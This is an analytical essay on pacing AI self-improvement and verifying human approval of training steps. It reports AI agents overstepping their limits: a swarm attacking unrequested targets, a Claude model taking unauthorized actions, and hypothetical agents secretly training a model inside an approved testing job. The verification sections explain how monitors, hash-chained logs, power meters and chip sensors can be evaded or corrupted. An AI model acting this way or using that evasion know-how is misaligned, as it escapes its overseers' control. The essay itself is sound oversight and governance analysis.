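In September, Anthropic's chief executive combined the two arguments in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet,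 a network of hijacked computers. On this view, speed is dangerous because AI systems become more capable before anyone has corrected their aims.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can now study these problems in real systems, and he expects that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

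### Would AI systems improve themselves unasked?

The argument from autonomy is most worrying if AI systems would pursue self-improvement on their own. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many would have good reasons not to. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses words like "want" and "fear" for how a goal-seeking system would behave, and his argument doesn't depend on whether it has feelings. It has three premises:

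1. A more capable system threatens a less capable one for the same reasons that it threatens people.
2. Systems that can improve themselves will probably recognise this danger before they are able to remove it.
3. Such systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race in self-improvement.

He concludes that self-improvement is somewhat unlikely even once it is possible. In his example, an AI system that makes paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel, and the stronger system starts to dismantle the hardware the first one runs on. Giving the stronger system the same goal may not help, because the two would still compete if each got credit only for the paper clips it made itself.

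The second premise depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving oneself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. A system that could improve itself before it could recognise the danger might go ahead. Salib thinks safer orders are much more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger, while alignment is hard even for people. He predicts progress will level off for a time at about the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

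That qualification matters because companies, not AI systems, currently decide whether to build a successor, and a company can retrain or replace a model that refuses to help. Progress at Anthropic has sped up rather than levelled off, although Salib could reply that today's models aren't yet the goal-seeking systems he had in mind.

His first premise also gives a model a motive for sabotage. If a successor with different goals is a threat, a model that can't prevent the successor might try to pass its own goals on to it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies use only older models for AI research, partly to delay when a model could do this. But a system that cares only about finishing its current task may have no reason to mind what a later model does.

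If Salib is right, agents are less likely to start a training run that nobody requested, as in case 5. His argument is much less reassuring about research that a company has ordered, which is the source of the worry about speed.

### How AI research could speed itself up

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that AI progress could become extremely fast even without more computer chips. Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, those researchers improve the software further, and the cycle repeats. Diminishing returns work against this, since researchers find the easy improvements first.

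The balance depends on the returns to research effort, usually written *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as efficient supports twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

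| Returns to research (*r*) | Time for four successive doublings, if the first takes 6 months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 and 6 months | Progress is steady |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | Progress speeds up |

With *r* at 2, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That is impossible, so something must stop the process first, but progress could be large before then. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past improvements in algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

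Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles. Training a model from scratch takes months, and experiments often need a lot of computing power. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so each could keep getting faster. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson guesses a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year. He puts the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%.

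The largest disagreement is over whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this in two ways and gets opposite answers. In its main model, research labour can largely replace computing power. In its alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers don't help if all the computing power is already in use.

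The estimates of *r* are also shaky. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when it doesn't. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, finds the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain and recommends targeted experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says self-improvement could also stall if developers can't produce good enough feedback and evaluations at the necessary scale.

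### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic.

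METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
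| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that guess is right and Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, its pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

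Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the main finding significant despite these limits, but notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

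For overall progress to double in speed, researchers have to become much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better software. If each normally supplies half of it and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to become nine times as productive, because the speed of software progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity.

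Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Both numbers are uncertain, since her calculation rests on a very simple model and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. He was surprised that others were surprised, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

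METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. If its main estimate is right, the pace of Anthropic's progress doubled while people were still closely involved. This supports the argument from speed, because an approval clause that accepts any employee's consent would not have prevented the doubling. It shows that a company can speed up a great deal before it reaches full autonomy, though it doesn't show that double speed is too fast.

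### Rules that limit the pace

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a speed limit on RSI as part of a law that would also include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and "pacing the frontier". He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The speed limit is a fixed waiting period after training during which a company may not use a new, significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. He presents it as a way to separate routine AI assistance from models that build their successors without people. Regulators would have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable and which uses counted as improving a successor, but not how autonomous a piece of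 research was.

Parts of the proposal do require something like approval. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the government or licensed testers could block a model's internal training as well as its release. "Pacing the frontier" would add capability checkpoints, which would bar a company from training or deploying a model past a set level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

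Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is still allowed. Amodei calls this an experiment. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He says no safety incident prompted the delay, which helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

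The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published stronger proposals in August. Lifland and colleagues describe four options for the American government:

- **A temporary pause:** companies stop making their most capable models better, including models they use only internally.
- **Compute allocation:** companies spend at least, for example, 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else.
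- **A mandatory lag:** companies use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months ago for AI research.
- **A risk limit:** outside assessors judge each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit ideal in principle but hard to implement well. Their example limit of 1% risk per month is less strict than it sounds, because it adds up to about 11% over a year.

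In November Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed directly capping the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though they doubt this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think caps are about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research at once, while a lag has more effect in the long run.

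Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* suggests a simpler rule, that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then see how capable the models doing the research were. But the rule would also give a company a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, so that its researchers could use it.

### What a waiting period achieves

If each generation has to help build the next, a waiting period sets a minimum time for any series of generations, however fast the research becomes. Six generations take at least 84 days with a 14-day wait, and at least 360 to 540 days with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

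How much a wait slows research depends on how long a generation would otherwise take. The next table assumes that research stops completely during the wait, which overstates the slowdown.

| Time to build one generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 8% longer | 33% longer | 49% longer |
| 30 days | 1.5 times as long | 3 times | 4 times |
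| 7 days | 3 times as long | 9.6 times | 13.9 times |

The 14-day wait matters little while each generation of models takes half a year, but it could matter a lot if recursive self-improvement (RSI) shortens that to weeks. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The comparison fits the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), in which how quickly the feedback becomes apparent depends partly on the delay before a gain in ability speeds up research. A waiting period lengthens that delay.

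But 14 days is a short delay. It allows up to 26 generations a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait. If each generation doubled software efficiency, it could increase in a year by at most 67 million-fold with the 14-day wait, 64-fold with the 60-day wait and 16-fold with the 90-day wait. The need for chips and experiments, rather than the 14-day wait, would probably stop the process long before it reached 67 million-fold.

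Research continues during the wait because the company keeps using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in the AI Futures Project's model of the path to superintelligence. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. They attribute the small effect to the previous model being only slightly less capable than the new one. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. For comparison, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects it to take 1.5 years at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.

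For a company that trains new versions continuously, a waiting period would create a lag. Its researchers would always have a model to use, but it would be at least 14 days old. At METR's estimate of double speed, 14 days brings about as much progress as four weeks at the earlier pace, and the nine-month lag about as much as a year and a half.

### Is a small start better than none?

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait grossly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations after RSI takes off would produce a model that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits would then postpone the catastrophe he expects by 84 days. He considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes that no progress occurs during the waits and that six generations are needed. Gould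 and Bostock's lower figure supports his objection to the first assumption.

Häggström's moral objection is that Amodei thinks a longer wait is right but won't adopt one unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid this, unconditionally. Anyone who shares Häggström's estimate of the danger will find that hard to dispute, but Amodei doesn't share it. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

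The value of a delay also depends on what people do during it. Two weeks of tests before each new model starts work could reveal a flaw that would otherwise spread to its successor, and finding one might matter more than the 84 days. But Anthropic's promise concerns how it uses the model, and a wait can end without anyone having shown that the model is safe.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that ties the two together. Nobody could use a new version of a model internally, except for safety testing, until a minimum period after the company had registered it with an auditor. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. Examples are the behaviour of large groups of agents and of models with long-term memory. In an emergency, the auditor could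 let the company use one version early to deal with a specific incident.

The best argument for starting with a short wait is that it forces companies to settle the practical details while mistakes do little harm. They have to decide when training has finished, which models are covered and how to keep staff from using a new model for the wrong work. Once these rules exist, a legislature can lengthen the wait by changing one number. A short wait is also easier to adopt when others have not. Amodei regards even a six-week delay as a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

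The risk is that the small number becomes the accepted one. The wait would need to grow as RSI sped up, which is when each extra day would set a company back most. Anthropic has already dropped one unilateral safety commitment because competitors might not match it, so a voluntary wait is least dependable when it is most needed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try some form of pacing soon and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless people work out the mechanisms now.

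### When approval works as a brake

A waiting period ends even if the model is unsafe. An approver can refuse permission, but might also grant it within an hour. Approval slows RSI only by adding time that the agents can't reduce. Suppose each round of research takes nine days of AI work followed by one day of human review, which must finish before the next round starts. If the agents become 100 times faster, a round takes 1.09 days instead of ten, so research speeds up about nine times. Even with much faster agents, research can't speed up more than ten times, because each round still includes a day of review.

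*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect this. In its model, the tasks in AI research depend on one another, so the tasks that only people can do slow the rest. As AI becomes more capable, the share of such tasks shrinks and they slow research less. A law requiring human approval would keep at least one task in that group.

Requiring human approval fails to slow self-improvement if the steps don't depend on one another and the company can add reviewers. It also fails if reviewers rush or leave the checking to AI systems. A company under competitive pressure has a reason to do all of these things, and none would violate a clause that requires only a human's consent. To make sure approval takes time, a law could set a minimum review period for each major model, during which the company could use the model only for testing.

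A regulator's limited capacity could have the same effect without anyone planning it. If an agency reviewed one new model at a time and took 90 days for each, it would limit the whole industry to four a year. Companies would complain about the queue, and legislators might respond with a deadline after which a model counts as approved unless the agency has refused it. If the deadline were 30 days and the agency were too overworked to finish its reviews in time, the approval requirement would become only a 30-day waiting period.

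## Verifying that approval took place

A refusal or a minimum review period slows research only if the company respects it. An outsider who wanted to know whether it had done so would need to check four things:

1. A record of the approval exists.
2. The approval came before the improvement step took effect.
3. No steps happened without approval.
4. The approver understood the step and could have refused it.

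Cryptography can largely establish whether a record exists and when someone made it, but it can't show whether the record is complete or what the approver was thinking.

### Records of approval

The basic tool is a digital signature. The approver holds a secret key, and a program uses it to compute a signature from the document. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one letter of the document has changed since it was signed.

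The signature has to cover the exact change, including the training code, data and settings, not just a message such as "looks good to me". These files are large and often secret, so in practice the approver signs a hash, a short string that a program computes from the files. Different files give different hashes, and an outsider can't reconstruct the files from the hash.

The reliability of an approval record also depends on who writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window shows that a user clicked to confirm, and the mail system shows that the email went out, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one. If that server's records are complete, this email refutes the firm's claim, because a click recorded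 by the agent's own software isn't an authorization. Similarly, a record of a manager approving a training method is weak evidence if the only copy is in a log that the agents can edit.

A company can make later changes to a log detectable by chaining its hashes, so that each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before. In a simplified example, the log records how many chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) a manager approved for each of three training runs. The chain starts from 1. For each entry, the company multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of chip-hours and keeps the last two digits.

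| Entry | Chip-hours approved | Fingerprint | Chip-hours after tampering | Fingerprint after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 47 | 40 | 47 |
| 2 | 25 | 54 | 95 | 24 |
| 3 | 60 | 38 | 60 | 28 |

Someone who raises the second approval from 25 to 95, perhaps to cover an oversized run, also changes the third entry's fingerprint. This rule is so simple that they could easily find other changes that bring the last fingerprint back to 38. Nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256, a standard function that real logs use.

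The company could still recalculate the whole chain after the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, points out that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest fingerprint kept outside the system. If a regulator received "38" on the day and the log now ends in "28", the regulator can tell that the log was changed. The regulator doesn't need to read the log until it has a reason to.

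Sending fingerprints to an outsider also helps show when an approval was given. The date on a signature proves little, because the signer controls the clock. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording the fingerprints of documents such as approval requests on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, while the documents stay private. A time-stamping service could serve the same purpose. Either would show that an approval existed by the time its fingerprint was recorded.

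This doesn't show that the training run began after 10:00. To help show that, the company could derive the run's random seed, a number that determines the order of the training data, among other things, from the service's receipt. Nobody could have known that seed before the receipt existed. An inspector could then rerun part of the training to check that the company had used it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and a verifier replays the stretches between them. Ansari thinks the method still needs research.

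A simpler solution is a computing system that cannot start a run until it has the necessary signatures. Nuclear forces use a similar two-person rule. In American missile launch centres, two officers must turn keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Ansari describes proposals for large training runs to start only after several parties, possibly including several governments, have signed. No prototype exists, and it is unclear what should happen if one of the parties doesn't respond.

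A second signature is easier to arrange inside a company. It would stop a lone engineer, or an AI agent with one stolen key, from granting approval, but it offers less protection if both signers report to the same boss. The two-person rule for nuclear launches has a similar limit, because the launch officers check only whether an order is genuine and don't judge whether it is wise.

### Steps that nobody approved

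Showing that no step happened without approval is much harder. Zhao proves part of this by comparing two imaginary histories. In one, an agent takes two approved actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes an unapproved action and doesn't log it. The logs are identical, so someone who reads only the log can't confirm that every action was approved. Signatures and chained hashes protect the entries in a log, but they can't show that the agent left an action out.

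Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. The software's hash chain flagged none of them, but a log outside the software flagged all 28.

The best outside record of AI research may be chip use. In computing-use accounting, an inspector estimates how much computing a company's chips can do, subtracts the work the company has declared and explained, and examines the remainder. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its records explain 98% of those hours, 672,000 remain unexplained. An unapproved run on 10,000 chips for the full two weeks would need 3.36 million chip-hours, so it couldn't fit within the unexplained hours.

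The unexplained 672,000 chip-hours could easily include small improvement steps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10²¹ computing operations, for around half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that many operations take about 700 chip-hours, so the unexplained time could contain 960 such experiments. Even if the company explained 99.9% of its chip-hours, the rest could contain 48.

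Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer may eventually need a large run to test them. Accounting is most likely to reveal a violation at that point.

The declared work is also hard to check, because the chips that serve customers can do AI research too. An agent planning an experiment uses a chip in much the same way as a chatbot planning a holiday. Reading the agent's output would reveal the difference, but it could also expose customers' conversations and company secrets. Automated filters could read the output instead, though Scher expects it to be very difficult to prove to outsiders that the filters cover everything.

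Training is easier to recognise. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm. The meter detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs. In small experiments, disguised training needed 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

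These results come from a simulated data centre. The method is also designed to detect the main training run. The simulation always included a few smaller background runs, each using roughly 1% of peak power, which the meter had to treat as normal.

A sensor on each chip could find smaller runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work and had a program flag anything that differed from the recording. The program caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with serving customers, typically within three seconds. But an operator can corrupt the reference recording by secretly training a model while the inspector is recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely,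 without causing any unusual alarms that would warn the inspector.

Even a perfect sensor of this kind can detect only that training took place, not whether it was approved, because approved and unapproved training draw the same current. Sensors are therefore most useful where all training is forbidden, such as in a data centre that should only be serving customers.

Hardware attestation could give more detail. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report on the software it is running. An inspector could compare the hash in that report with the one the approver signed. If they match, the approved program ran. According to Ansari, the H100 has some of the necessary features, but they don't yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly found security holes in similar features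 of other processors.

People can reveal things that neither logs nor chips record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a site's staff. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests the SEC's program as a model for AI, perhaps with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that they know of no forbidden research. This would be cheap, but he doubts it would work against a highly competent cheat.

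### What the approver understood

Zhao writes that even complete records cannot show some things, including whether the approver understood the work. A comprehension audit can test this, but only for the work that auditors select.

Logs can show that some approvals were given without review. If a manager receives 3,000 lines of new training code and signs 90 seconds later, the timestamps are enough to show that the manager didn't read it. A gap of two days proves much less, because the manager may have spent that time on something else.

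Investigators can more easily examine whether the approver could have refused, starting with what happened after earlier refusals. Interviews are important because people seldom pressure a colleague in writing. Staff are more likely to talk about this pressure if their managers aren't in the room and the law protects them from dismissal.

### Looking for the run in case 5

Suppose the agents in case 5, the unrequested training run, have 1,000 chips for two weeks to test existing models, and they use 5% of that time to train a better one. That is 16,800 chip-hours, enough for 24 experiments of the size Scher mentions, but only 0.05% of what the company's 100,000 chips provide over the same two weeks.

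| Method | Would it reveal the run? |
|---|---|
| Signed and chained approval log | No. It shows only that nobody approved such a run, not that one happened. |
| The agents' own activity log | Only if they record the run honestly. |
| Job records outside the agents' control | Yes, if the agents started a separate job. Probably not if they trained the model inside the testing job. |
| Two signatures to start a run | It would block a separate job, but not training inside a job that already has both signatures. |
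| Computing-use accounting | Unlikely. The company has already declared these chip-hours as testing. |
| Power meter for the whole data centre | Very unlikely, because the run is too small. |
| Current sensor on each chip | Probably, if the chips should only be testing models and the reference recording is sound. |
| Hardware attestation | Only if the chip's report covers code that the agents write during the job. |
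| Inspectors | Yes, if they compare reliable job records with approvals and look in the right place. |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Not until a person notices the run. |

The most promising clue is the log kept by the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. If the agents submit their training run as a separate job, a simple program can detect, perhaps within seconds, that the job has no matching approval. But if they train the model inside the testing job, the log shows only an approved job using its usual chips.

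An approver could close this gap by signing the exact code for the testing job. But research agents write new code all day, and under a programme authorization nobody approves each version. The company could instead detect training by having a storage system outside the agents' control flag any new file of weights, since testing a model doesn't normally change its weights. This would miss a file that the agents had disguised as something else.

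Case 5 is particularly hard for methods that rely on people. A company that hides a large training run needs many employees to keep quiet, and any of them could report it to a regulator. In case 5, there may be nobody who can report the run, because no employee knows about it. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's systems could find the run, but they would have to know what to search for among millions of records.

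### What is ready now

The verification methods closest to ready rely mostly on people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six methods: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think the last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that countries could probably get round the technical methods until much more research is done. Their report covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes most individual improvement steps.

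Scher reaches a similar conclusion about 28 methods for verifying limits on AI research. Whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements from staff would be straightforward to introduce, but checking what chips are doing requires significant research first. Ansari rates physical inspections, cloud companies' usage records and rough power monitoring as deployable now. He cites an estimate that building reliable compute meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

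The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could verify some agreements with existing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, since inspectors could start work years before the new chips arrived.

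This research is mainly about detecting whether a country or company is doing something forbidden, such as training a very large model. An approval clause is harder to verify because it allows the same activity once a human has approved it, so an inspector has to find the training run and then match it to a valid approval.

### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

A domestic regulator has a big advantage because it can compel a company to hand over records. It could require a developer to send a fingerprint of its approval log every hour, demand the full log whenever something looked wrong, and prosecute anyone who falsified it. It could also have a separate organisation keep the scheduler's records.

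The United States hasn't gone that far. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports don't replace external oversight.

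A rival state can't compel the other country's developers to do anything. The other government might also help its developers cheat, so China would have little reason to trust an approval log whose only outside copy was in Washington. Both governments could hold copies of the log's cryptographic fingerprints without learning the companies' secrets. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that the developer need not be the only one to hold records of what a model did, because cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. But if a fingerprint didn't match, the two governments would have to agree on who could open the log.

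Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Inspectors can't install meters in a building that hasn't been declared. At present, a secret project also needs expert researchers, who might talk or attract attention by disappearing from public life. Once AI systems can do the research, the project will need only chips and will be harder to detect.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". It warned that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build. It also wanted any agreement to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

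Companies can already pause without verification. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions during a security test. But a competitor considering a pause of its own would want evidence beyond an announcement that the chips freed by the pause weren't being used for another training run.

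Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, objects that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, though a global pause is out of reach without it. Brakel, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to invest more in hardware verification so that a future agreement can include both China and the United States. The Safe AI Forum, which hosted the Beijing meeting, published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how the two countries might cooperate on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, recommend turning broad goals into concrete claims that each side can check. The phrase "without human approval" is still far from concrete enough to check.

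The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that even if governments could reliably detect cheating, they couldn't force a large and powerful country to stop. It adds that a working pause would require surveillance of computing worldwide. The point about force is right, but it applies to most arms control agreements. Countries often keep these agreements because they expect the other parties to stop complying too if they catch them cheating, and that threat depends on detection.

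The threat also depends on having time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which the world's supply of computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumes development needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Inspections fast enough to expose a cheat in time during the first year might therefore be too slow a few years later.
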